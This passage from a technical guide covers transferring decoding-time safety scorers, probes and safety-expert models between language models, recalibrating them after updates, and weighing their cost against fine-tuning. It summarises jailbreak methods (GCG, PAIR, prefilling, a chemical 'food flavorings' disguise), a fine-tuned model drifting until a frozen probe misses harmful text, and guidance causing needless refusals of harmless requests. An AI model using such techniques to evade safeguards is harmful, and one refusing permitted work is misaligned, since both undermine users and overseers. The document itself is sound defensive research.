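The simplest obstacle is the tokenizer. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000, and the same token number stands for different text in each. A one-pass scorer like SAFFRON-1 outputs one score per vocabulary entry, so with a new tokenizer its scores would be assigned to the wrong tokens. Qiu and colleagues list as a limitation that each tokenizer needs its own scorer, though models with the same tokenizer can share one.

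A scorer that reads text and outputs a single number is less restricted. The decoding procedure can convert each candidate to text and retokenize it with the scorer's own tokenizer. Word fragments are still a problem. If the base model writes "ammonia" as "amm" and "onia", but the scorer has a single token for the whole word, the scorer has to rate a prefix ending in "amm", which it rarely or never saw in training. Comparing blocks that end at a space avoids most of these cases.

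Hidden states are a worse obstacle because a scorer that reads them can fail without an error message. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers per token, so a head trained on one would run on the other. Its scores would be meaningless, though, because the two models encode text differently.

Even if the scorer can process its input correctly, the value it should predict may have changed, because another model may finish the same prefix differently. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the answer so far is "First, you should". Model A completes this prefix safely 70% of the time and model B only 10% of the time. A scorer fitted on A rates the prefix at 0.70, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts it. For B, the filter should reject it, because 90% of the completions will be unsafe.

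The damage depends on the guidance rule. Suppose only two words can come next:

| Next word | A's probability | Value under A | B's probability | Value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "call" | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| "try" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Now let each rule choose the next word for model B, which then finishes the answer unaided. The chance of a safe answer is:

| Rule | Scorer fitted on A | Scorer fitted on B |
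|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exponential rule, λ = 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Best of four one-word blocks | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Filter with threshold 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Of the three rules, the filter improves safety the most with B's own scores, but it has no effect with A's because both words pass. Blockwise guidance works equally well with either model's scores, because it uses only their order and both models rate "call" as safer. The exponential rule loses some of its benefit with A's scores, because it depends on the gap between them. If the models disagreed about the order, A's scores would make every rule push B toward the less safe word.

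Some scorers predict targets that don't depend on the base model. SAFFRON-1 predicts a guard model's rating of the text so far, and Rashid and colleagues' truncated-pair scorer predicts which opening people would prefer in a fixed dataset. These scorers are therefore more portable than a value function, but they also don't reflect how the new model tends to continue a text.

### Reward models for complete answers

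A full-answer reward model estimates how safe a complete answer is, and that safety doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. Instructions for making a toxic gas, for example, are equally harmful from any model. A developer can therefore use the same reward model to run best-of-N on any base model that returns text, whatever its tokenizer.

The reward model's accuracy may still change, because a new model's answers may be longer, use more formatting or contain different mistakes from the answers it was trained on. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy across several domains, reports that its scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling well. For reinforcement learning, a good score is necessary but not sufficient, because the training set-up also matters. For PPO, the paper recommends "tak[ing] the recipe" of the best reward model and retraining it within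 one's own workflow, instead of using the downloadable version.

Shared lineage may be one of those factors. A reward model built from the same line of models as the language model was probably trained on more text with that model's typical phrasing and errors, although the two may also share blind spots. Lineage is likely to matter more in PPO than in best-of-N, because PPO keeps changing the language model to raise its reward score, which can lead to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Best-of-N only chooses among answers sampled from the base model.

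High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model will make another model's answers safer. When Wachi and colleagues used two reward models from other developers to rank answers from one Qwen model, one reward model raised the rate of harmful answers and the other lowered it. A developer who moves a reward model to a new base model should repeat this kind of test on the new model's answers.

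### Fine-tuned copies

The smallest change of model is to a fine-tuned copy of the original base model, which has the same size, tokenizer and architecture. Mudgal and colleagues tested this by applying their scorer to a copy of PaLM 2-XXS fine-tuned with DPO. The scorer had not been trained on the copy's answers. At a total KL divergence of about 5 from the original model, half from fine-tuning and half from guidance, the combination did slightly better than guidance alone.

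A divergence of 2.5 between the copy and the original is large enough that this success wasn't guaranteed. For final scores between 0 and 1, the values under two models can differ by up to

$$|V_A - V_B| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where KL is the divergence between their continuations. At 2.5 the limit is 0.96, which rules out almost nothing, and even a divergence of 0.1 allows a gap of 0.31. The similarity of two models in KL terms therefore says little about whether a scorer will transfer, and a developer has to measure it.

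The most direct safety measurement comes from the jailbreak test by Liu, Li and colleagues. They trained one scorer on answers from an aligned (safety-trained) version of Llama 3 8B and another on answers from an unaligned version, then guided each version with its own scorer and with the other version's. The table shows the share of answers to the 200 test prompts that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

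| Base model | No guidance | Scorer from the aligned model | Scorer from the unaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Llama 3 | 92.87% | 96.14% | 97.48% |
| Unaligned Llama 3 | 65.27% | 81.04% | 86.17% |

Both transferred scorers helped. On the unaligned model, the transferred scorer produced a 16-point improvement, three-quarters of the gain from the model's own scorer. With 200 prompts, that improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the 5-point gap between the two scorers could be.

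On the aligned model, the scorer borrowed from the unaligned model did slightly better than the aligned model's own. The difference is fewer than three prompts, so it may be due to chance. Still, if matching the scorer to its base model mattered most, the aligned model's own scorer should have done better. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the unaligned model's answers were more varied and so made better training data.

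A simpler explanation is that the unaligned model's answers included more unsafe examples. The first round of training used 19,200 answers. If the models failed as often on the training prompts as on the test prompts, about 1,400 of the aligned model's answers were unsafe, compared with about 6,700 of the unaligned model's. A less aligned related model may therefore be a good source of the unsafe examples that an aligned model rarely produces.

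Transfer is easier in this test than it would be in some deployments. Liu, Li and colleagues used a beam search over blocks, which depends only on the order of the scores. A scorer trained on the aligned model probably overestimates how safely the unaligned model will finish, but if it overestimates by a similar amount everywhere, the order stays the same. The same overestimate could have made a filter with a fixed threshold perform much worse.

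### Other sizes in the same family

Mudgal and colleagues also tested their scorers on models of a different size, because the base model "may change frequently" in production. They used scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS, without retraining, to guide two larger models. On PaLM 2-S they rewarded only answer length, and on PaLM 2-XS they rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. In both tests the guided model did about as well as best-of-N, the strongest baseline. They conclude that the scorer "generalizes well" to other base models.

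The paper describes the new base models as completely different, but all the models tested were from the PaLM 2 family. Models in one family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so they are likely to continue a given prefix in similar ways. The tests support reusing a scorer when a developer moves to a larger model in the same family, but they don't show how the scorer would perform with a Llama or Qwen model.

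Comparing the transferred scorer with best-of-N shows whether it is useful, but measuring how much performance was lost in the transfer would require a scorer trained on PaLM 2-XS. Guidance for helpfulness and harmlessness fell short of best-of-N on the scorer's original model but matched it on PaLM 2-XS. Best-of-N may have gained less on the larger model, since the scorer is unlikely to have become more accurate on a new model.

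Liu, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on instruction-following. They trained a scorer on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and also used it with a smaller and a larger Llama model.

| Base model | Average reward, unguided | Guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (home) | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

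The gains were about as large on the two new models as on the model the scorer was trained on. The guided 1-billion-parameter model scored higher than the unguided 3-billion-parameter one. Again, there are no scorers trained on the two new models for comparison. The rewards measure general quality, not safety, and appear to come from the same reward model that labelled the training answers.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, take a different route to larger models by training a scorer that never refers to the base model. Their "autoregressive" reward model is itself a language model, and the reward of an answer is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens:

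$$r(y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

They train it on ordinary preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that preferred answers get higher totals. During decoding, the guided probability of each token is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\;\pi_r(y_t)^{1/\beta}$$

where a smaller β gives stronger guidance. Suppose β = 1 and the reward model gives a safe word a probability of 0.4 and a risky word 0.1. If one base model gives these words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, guidance makes them equally likely. If another gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the safe word rises to 17%. In both cases guidance multiplies the odds in favour of the safe word by four, whichever model is writing.

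Xu and colleagues prove that any reward r for complete answers can be put in this form without changing how answers to the same prompt compare. Subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all possible answers to the prompt turns the reward into a valid log-probability. Comparisons stay the same because every answer's reward falls by the same amount. But the proof concerns complete answers, while the decoding rule works token by token, so like the exponential rule, it generally misses the optimum over complete answers.

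According to Xu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reward model of this kind can guide a 70-billion-parameter model without training it. The larger model is far above the usual size in this field. The scorer rates the whole vocabulary in one pass, so it adds only about 10% to the larger model's computation. It must share the base model's vocabulary because the rule multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token. In one example, a version trained on harmlessness data from PKU-SafeRLHF gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" in answers about dealing with people who disagree.

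### What a small model cannot pass on

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, tested transfer across model sizes much more broadly, though for general fine-tuning and not for safety. They trained a "value network" alongside a frozen small model, on example conversations, to predict how fine-tuning would change each logit. They then added the network's output to the logits of a larger model. Despite its name, the network doesn't estimate the value of a prefix, but like a transferred safety scorer, it has to work with a model it wasn't trained with.

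In one comparison, a version of the network that also took the base model's predictions as input did slightly better than a text-only version on the original 1.1-billion-parameter model, but worse when moved to a 7-billion-parameter model. Using information from the base model's internals or outputs seems to make a scorer more accurate on its original model but less portable.

The next table compares the network trained with Llama 2 7B against full fine-tuning of each base model on the same kind of data. The general score is from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. The toxicity score is from ToxiGen, and lower is better.

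| Base model | General score: fine-tuned | With network | Toxicity: fine-tuned | With network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (home) | 5.93 | 5.96 | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.23 | 6.34 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.08 | 6.56 | 0 | 43.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 5.47 | 5.64 | 83.2 | 56.8 |

Transfer worked very well as measured by the general score, even on CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. It worked badly on the larger Llama 2 models as measured by the toxicity score. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic text from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but toxic text was about as common with the network as it had been with its original model, or only somewhat less common.

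The likely reason is that fine-tuning on these conversations never taught the 7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text, so the network had no such behavior to transfer. A safety scorer trained on harm labels would have a more suitable target. Still, the result shows that general quality scores, which most of these tests use to judge a transfer, can miss this kind of problem.

Lu and colleagues also tried penalizing large changes to the logits, to stop the network from fitting its home model too closely. When the 1.1-billion-parameter network guided Llama 2 70B, the penalty raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 12.4% to 24.9%, but it also raised the toxicity score from 42.1 to 70. With the 7-billion-parameter network, the penalty lowered the toxicity score from 43.6 to 27.5. A developer who uses such a penalty would have to check safety separately at each network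 size.

### Another developer's model with the same tokenizer

Models from different developers can share a tokenizer. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch by researchers outside Meta, uses Llama 2's tokenizer, so a scorer built from it can guide Llama 2 directly. Lu and colleagues built a network of the same size from TinyLlama. On Llama 2 7B, it reached a general score of 4.62, compared with 5.96 for the network trained on that model. The smaller network was also much weaker on TinyLlama itself, so most of the difference may be due to its size.

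Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, used TinyLlama for safety. Their method trains a small language model as a safety expert, then compares its next-token probabilities with the base model's at every step. It adds up the disagreement over time, with older disagreements fading. When the total passes a threshold, the procedure mixes the two sets of probabilities:

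$$q = p_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(p_{\text{expert}} - p_{\text{base}})$$

Before generating a response, the base model rates how risky the prompt is. The weight α is 0.9 for risky prompts and 0.1 for the rest. The expert is a model that generates safer text, not a learned scorer of prefixes, so it doesn't predict how the base model will complete them.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. GCG adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt until it works. The openings in the prefilling attack were ten tokens long.

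| Base model | Expert | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | TinyLlama, 1.1B | 96% → 4% | 76% → 6% | 67% → 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0% → 2% | 10% → 2% | 50% → 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | smallest Qwen3 | 0% → 0% | 26% → 8% | 3% → 1% |

Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so TinyLlama guided a model from a separate line and greatly improved its safety. The rule for applying the expert mattered at least as much as the expert itself. When Shen and colleagues used the same TinyLlama expert in SafeDecoding, an earlier method for mixing two models' probabilities, GCG attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 92% of the time.

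The protection also reduced how often the models gave useful answers to harmless requests written to sound alarming, from 79% to 65% for Vicuna and from 60% to 45% for Qwen3.

Mudgal and colleagues and Liu, Li and colleagues report positive results, from PaLM 2 and Llama, for moving a separate text-reading scorer between closely related models. Shen and colleagues write that decoding-time safety methods have shown "limited cross-model generalization". Both claims can be true, because Shen and colleagues are reviewing two kinds of earlier method that don't use a separate scorer. One steers a model's hidden states along directions that developers have to compute for each model. The other has the model write, judge its own text and rewind, so it depends on the model's own judgment of what is unsafe.

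Shen and colleagues report that their method transfers within a model family, and they name tokenization as the barrier to wider transfer. They claim in their introduction that the expert transfers "across model families", but in their experiments each family had its own expert. The TinyLlama case comes closest to an exception.

### A different tokenizer

Lu and colleagues tried to cross the tokenizer barrier with a translation table. For each token in one vocabulary, an algorithm looks for the token in the other whose spelling is closest, measured by how many letters one would have to change. The result is a matrix W that converts the base model's logits to the network's vocabulary, where the two can be added:

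$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_{\text{base}}\,W + z_{\text{network}}$$

The token conversion is crude. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times the size of Llama 2's, so many Llama 3 tokens have no good equivalent in Llama 2. In a check on the training text, the mapped tokens matched the correct ones only 42% of the time.

When Lu and colleagues used the TinyLlama-based network with Llama 3 8B in this way, only the version they had trained with three base models in turn produced acceptable text. It could hold a basic conversation but did worse than networks built from Llama 3.2, which needed no token translation. Translation can also turn one token into several, and the base model then has to continue from a sequence it would never have generated.

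A second approach keeps most of the scorer and replaces the parts tied to the vocabulary. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Memory Decoder* with a 0.5-billion-parameter add-on that supplies specialist knowledge in fields like medicine and law. The add-on worked without changes on Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. To move it to Llama, they reset its input and output layers, which hold the entries for each token, and trained it further. A one-pass safety scorer has the same structure, so its developer could try this method instead of training a new scorer, but Cao and colleagues did not test it on a safety task.

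Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, translate only what they need at each step. Their "anchor" is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and it helps to write the first few tokens of an answer by a model that lacks such training:

1. The anchor lists its 50 likeliest next tokens. The procedure turns each into text and cuts the text up again with the other model's tokenizer.
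2. If the result is a single token, it gets a weight of α times the anchor's probability plus (1 − α) times the other model's. The default α is 0.5. If the result is several tokens, which happens for about 12% of the anchor's tokens between families, the procedure drops it.
3. The three tokens with the highest weights each start a candidate answer. The procedure extends each one in the same way to a length of about six tokens.
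4. The unsafe model finishes all three answers alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Suppose the anchor gives "I", as in "I can't help", a probability of 0.70 and "Sure" 0.02, while the other model gives them 0.10 and 0.60. The mixed weights are 0.40 for "I" and 0.31 for "Sure", so "I" becomes the more likely of the two.

Like Shen and colleagues' expert, the anchor is a model that generates safe text rather than scoring prefixes. But the translation step would work equally well for a one-pass scorer's output, and the tests include one of the few safety results for transfer between models with different tokenizers. The table shows how often specialised judge models classified answers to harmful requests as safe. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, while those in WildJailbreak are hidden in longer stories and instructions.

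| Base model | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% → 98.3% | 21.5% → 30.1% |
| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 59.2% → 99.0% | 22.5% → 27.1% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 78.5% → 98.1% | 43.2% → 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 46.9% → 91.3% | 19.2% → 25.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (same tokenizer as the anchor) | 95.6% → 99.4% | 27.6% → 32.6% |

The method worked very well on plain requests but barely worked on disguised ones. Chawla and colleagues explain that the anchor controls only the opening of the answer, so it doesn't stop harmful content that appears later. They report similar results with Llama-3.1-70B.

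The safety gain doesn't prove that much information passed between the models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests when every answer was forced to begin with the same opening, compared with 94.4% under the full method. This opening led it to refuse only slightly more harmless requests, 23.7% compared with 22.3% on one test. On plain requests, most of the benefit seems to come from starting the answer with a refusal, which doesn't require an anchor. The anchor's safety training did matter within the full method, where replacing the anchor with a version that lacked this training lowered refusal rates by about 25 percentage points.

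The anchor's tendency to refuse also transferred. On XSTest, which contains many harmless questions with alarming words in them, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 40%. The method takes about five times as long as normal decoding with three candidates, and about twice as long with one candidate and no judge. The faster setting reduced accuracy on school mathematics and medical questions by only 0.4 percentage points.

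How safe a prefix is depends on the model that continues it. After six tokens of help from the anchor, DeepSeek-Math would begin with a refusal and then supply the harmful answer anyway, so Chawla and colleagues had to extend the anchor's control to 20 tokens. A model with safety training would almost certainly have gone on refusing from the same six-token opening. A prefix scorer trained on that model would therefore have rated the opening as very safe, which would have been badly wrong for DeepSeek-Math.

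Neither Mudgal and colleagues nor Liu, Li and colleagues tried their prefix scorers outside one model family, so their results don't cover this kind of failure. A developer who moves a scorer to another family should expect to need at least a new threshold, and should run the acceptance test for a new base model before relying on the scorer.

### A model available only through an interface

Many of the strongest models are available only through their developers' interfaces, which hide the weights and hidden states and may show probabilities for just a few tokens. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, designed a prefix scorer for this situation. It is a separate network that reads only text, and it learns the value function from answers that the closed model has already written. At each step it rates the k likeliest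 tokens, and the guided probabilities follow

$$q(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\beta V(z)} & \text{if } z \text{ is among the top } k\\ p(z)\,e^{\beta \bar V} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where β is the guidance strength and V̄ is the average value of the k rated tokens. If the two likeliest tokens have values of 0.9 and 0.3, every other token counts as 0.6, so guidance treats the tokens it hasn't rated as average.

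In tests of Llama 2 7B, an open model, on HH-RLHF, this method had a higher win rate than DPO and about the same win rate as best-of-128, using at most a sixth of best-of-128's computation. Han and colleagues also used it to improve GPT-3.5's use of software tools without access to the model's weights. This shows that a developer can guide a closed model with an outside value function, but the experiment tested tool use, not safety. The method also isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the scorer learns from answers by the same model it guides.

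Training a new scorer this way may be easier than moving an old one. One round of Liu, Li and colleagues' instruction-following recipe uses 40,000 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each, or at most 41 million tokens in total. At $10 per million output tokens, sampling them would cost about $400. A second round would be harder, because the closed model would have to generate answers under the scorer's guidance.

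The interface's output limits the other methods more severely. Lu and colleagues' network and Chawla and colleagues' translation both need the base model's next-token probabilities, including those of unlikely tokens. If the interface returns only text but can continue a given prefix, blockwise guidance still works. If it returns only complete answers, the developer can use only best-of-N with a full-answer reward model, whose target doesn't depend on the hidden model. The provider may also update that model without changing its name, which would change the value function without any sign in the interface.

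## Keeping a scorer in service

A scorer with fixed weights can become less accurate after launch because the base model, the safety policy and users' requests change. Its operators have to notice the decline, redo the parts that no longer work, and decide from time to time whether guidance is still worth using.

### What forces a refit

Five changes require the developer to set a new threshold or penalty, but they differ in how much of the existing work the developer can keep.

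| Change | Labels | Scorer that reads text | Head on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base model, same tokenizer | new ones for calibration and testing | keep if it passes the acceptance test | retrain, unless the new model is a close relative and the head passes |
| New tokenizer | new ones for calibration and testing | keep if it outputs one number and passes; a one-pass scorer needs new token layers and more training | retrain |
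| Changed safety policy | relabel the training answers | retrain | retrain |
| New kind of harmful request | collect and label examples | retrain with the examples added | retrain with the examples added |
| Changed traffic | label a sample of the new traffic | retrain only if it fails on the sample | retrain only if it fails on the sample |

A policy change requires the most rework because it makes the old labels wrong. If the developer has kept the training answers, a judge model can relabel them without sampling new ones. One candidate is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open OpenAI model that reads a written policy each time it classifies a text. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI's internal version lets the company update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview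 of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and costly to run. The model therefore seems better suited to relabelling answers than to scoring every token.

A small addition to the policy may not require retraining the old scorer. Einbinder and colleagues suggest giving each objective its own threshold and dividing the allowed false interventions among the objectives. A developer who limits false interventions to 5% could allot 4% to the existing scorer and 1% to a new scorer for, say, medical advice.

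Some new attacks exploit limits on what the scorer reads, and more labels alone won't fix that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes users who got Anthropic's Claude models to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The classifier that checked answers didn't have the question, so it missed the disguised terms. Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers then found 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, but the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

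Traffic can change without any attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes (small classifiers on hidden states) trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A probe that averages over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage: 20 harmful tokens in a 20,000-token prompt make up a thousandth of the average. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead improved accuracy on long prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. A prefix scorer trained on 200-token answers may have the same problem once users start pasting in whole documents.

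Fine-tuning the base model to score well on a frozen probe of its hidden states can also shift those states until the probe no longer detects harmful text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this effect, but also found that harmful text remained detectable when researchers refitted the probe after each update.

### Why the threshold has to be set again

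Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how updating the base model affects a safety probe that is left unchanged. They trained a linear probe to recognise harmful prompts, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and ran the same prompts through the model's next version. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the rate of flagging harmless prompts at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

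The share of harmless prompts the probe flagged rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the original. Moving from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite effect, and the probe flagged almost no harmless prompts but caught only 36.5% of harmful ones, down from 73.8%. In all 18 comparisons, the probe still ranked prompts about as well as before. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, never changed by more than 0.0058.

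A small shift in scores can greatly change the share of harmless prompts that a threshold flags, because the threshold lies in the tail of their scores. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of −1.67 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update moves the mean to −3.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the same threshold flags 4.8%. If the harmful prompts' scores rise by about as much, the ranking of harmful prompts relative to harmless ones hardly changes.

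Shire and Kim turned this calculation into a quick check that needs only stored harmless prompts. In their first set of updates, the check raised an alarm in 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and raised none in 90% of the others. A check based on ranking flagged only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

Penalties go out of date for a related reason. In the earlier best-of-N example, the careful answer beat the risky one by 2.6 to 1.8 with a penalty weight of 0.6 on harm. Suppose a more capable base model writes risky answers whose reward is one point higher, with the same harm score. The risky answer now wins by 2.8 to 2.6, and the developer has to raise the weight above 0.67 for the careful answer to win again, even if both scoring models are right about every answer.

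In Shire and Kim's first set, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This required no new labels, because a harmless prompt stays harmless whichever model receives it. Guidance needs a little more work because value-filtered decoding calibrates on the base model's own safe answers. The new model has to generate new answers, and a judge has to label them.

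The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the stored set, the reset put the threshold so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, argue that developers should retrain such classifiers at every model update. In their simulation, drift in the hidden states cut the AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance level, while the classifier's confidence stayed high. But they simulated the drift instead of updating a model, and it may have been larger than they report. By their formula, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions is about 60% as long as the hidden state, enough to turn it by about 31°, whereas they report 1°.

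Shire and Kim's results on real updates are better evidence, and they suggest that a head can often keep working after an update within one line of models. However, they tested heads on classifying prompts, which is easier than forecasting how an unfinished answer will end.

### An acceptance test for a new base model

The operator should run the test through the production service rather than a separate research script, because Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs can act as jailbreaks.

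1. The new model answers a sample of ordinary prompts and a set of harmful requests without guidance. A judge model that supplied none of the scorer's training labels marks each finished answer as safe or unsafe.
2. The scorer rates each answer as it stood after 5, 20, 50 and 100 tokens. At each length, the operator groups the prefixes by score and compares the average score with the share of answers that ended safely.
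3. The operator sets the threshold or penalty again, then runs the guided model on prompts that played no part in setting it. The judge marks these answers too.
4. The guided model answers harmless prompts, including some that sound alarming, and the operator counts false interventions and needless refusals.
5. The old model answers the same prompts with its old settings, for comparison.

The second step needs few labels because one label per answer can be used for all four lengths. However, it needs many unsafe answers, and most must come from the harmful requests, since 750 ordinary answers with a 2% violation rate would contain only about 15. If the scores aren't probabilities, the operator can only check that higher-scoring groups end safely more often. In the fourth step, counting changed answers works for a filter, but the exponential rule changes nearly all answers, so the operator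 should compare refusals and helpfulness instead.

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the operator needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

answers. For a violation rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 750. Other questions need different numbers:

| Question | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Is the violation rate near 2%, to within 1 point? | about 750 |
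| Is the false-intervention rate near 5%, to within 1.5 points? | about 810 |
| Did the new version cut violations from 2% to 1%? (80% chance of detecting it) | about 2,300 from each version |

The judged answers should be to different prompts, since ten answers to one prompt are much less informative than one answer to each of ten prompts. If the judge finds no violations in 750 answers, the true rate could still be 0.4%.

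The judge's errors matter a lot when violations are rare. If 2% of answers are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 1% of safe answers would give a measured rate of 2.8%, and about a third of the answers it marked would be safe. With 750 answers it would mark only about 21, so people can read all of them, along with a sample of the ones it passed. A judge from another developer is preferable because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the scorer.

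### Total cost compared with fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning costs more at each model update, while guidance costs more on every day in between. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose refitting a scorer takes 100 GPU-hours and fine-tuning takes 1,000, serving the model uses 10,000 GPU-hours a month, and guidance adds 12.5%, as a one-pass scorer an eighth the size of the base model would. Guidance saves 900 GPU-hours at the update and then costs 1,250 a month, so the saving is gone in about three weeks. In general, it lasts

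$$\text{months} = \frac{\text{fine-tuning cost} - \text{refit cost}}{\text{monthly serving cost} \times \text{overhead}}$$

Guidance uses fewer GPU-hours only if the next update comes sooner than that. The table shows GPU-hours per year for different amounts of traffic, counting only the work at each update and the extra compute for serving.

| Updates per year | Fine-tuning | Guidance, 1,000 serving hours a month | Guidance, 10,000 | Guidance, 100,000 |
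|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 15,100 | 150,100 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 15,400 | 150,400 |
| 12 | 12,000 | 2,700 | 16,200 | 151,200 |
| 52 | 52,000 | 6,700 | 20,200 | 155,200 |

A small service that changes models every quarter uses less compute with guidance, but a large one would have to change models every two days for guidance to save compute. The overhead of guidance matters just as much. At 10,000 serving hours a month, a head that added only 1% overhead would take nine months to use up the saving. Blockwise guidance with four candidates, which takes about 4.5 times as much compute as plain decoding, would use it up in less than a day.

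GPU-hours don't measure the quality of the result. In the comparison by Chittepu and colleagues, fine-tuning with Safe RLHF gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any guided method, so a developer with heavy traffic has reason to prefer fine-tuning on both compute and quality. Guidance can still be useful to that developer as a stopgap after a policy change, because a new scorer can be deployed quickly and removed once a fine-tuned model is ready.

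### Steering without a trained scorer

Some methods avoid training a scorer. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the base model's hidden states while it writes. *RISA* (2026) describes how developers can compute such a vector from pairs of contrasting prompts, and how earlier researchers found a single "refusal direction" in the hidden states. Removing this direction makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Because constant steering can cause needless refusals, newer methods steer only when some signal suggests a risk. *ALTSTEER* (2026) warns that these signals can be unstable across subject areas. Developers must also recompute the vector after an update, although that takes much less work than training a head.

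Prompting methods are simpler still. Self-Reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and Self-Exam has the model check its own answer. Shen and colleagues compared both with their small safety expert. The attacks in the table prefill the first ten tokens of the model's answer. An XSTest error is a wrong decision about a harmful request or a harmless one that sounds harmful.

| Method | Vicuna-7B: attacks that succeed | mathematics problems solved | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeed | mathematics problems solved | XSTest errors |
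|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 21.5% | 50% | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| Self-Reminder | 16% | 11.4% | 4% | 69.1% | 32.4% |
| Self-Exam | 29% | 17.3% | 27% | 77.7% | 18.4% |
| Safety expert | 5% | 17.8% | 3% | 78.8% | 21.8% |

On Llama, the one-line reminder blocked prefilling attacks almost as well as the expert, but it lowered the mathematics score by 12 points and doubled the XSTest errors. The expert did much less damage. The expert's advantage disappears on a model that already has strong safety training. On Qwen3-8B, Self-Exam matched the expert against attacks that used another language model to rewrite the prompt, and neither lowered the mathematics score.

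An operator whose base model already recognises most harmful requests should therefore try self-checking first. Self-checking needs no refitting, but the model has to process each answer again, and users have to wait for the check to finish if the operator wants to withhold bad answers.

### Output filters and production use

A filter that reads only text is the easiest safeguard to keep when the model changes, because it runs outside the model. *BarrierSteer* (2026) cites this as the appeal of text filters, but also notes that they rely mainly on patterns in the text. Filters that read hidden states, like heads, must be refitted when the model changes.

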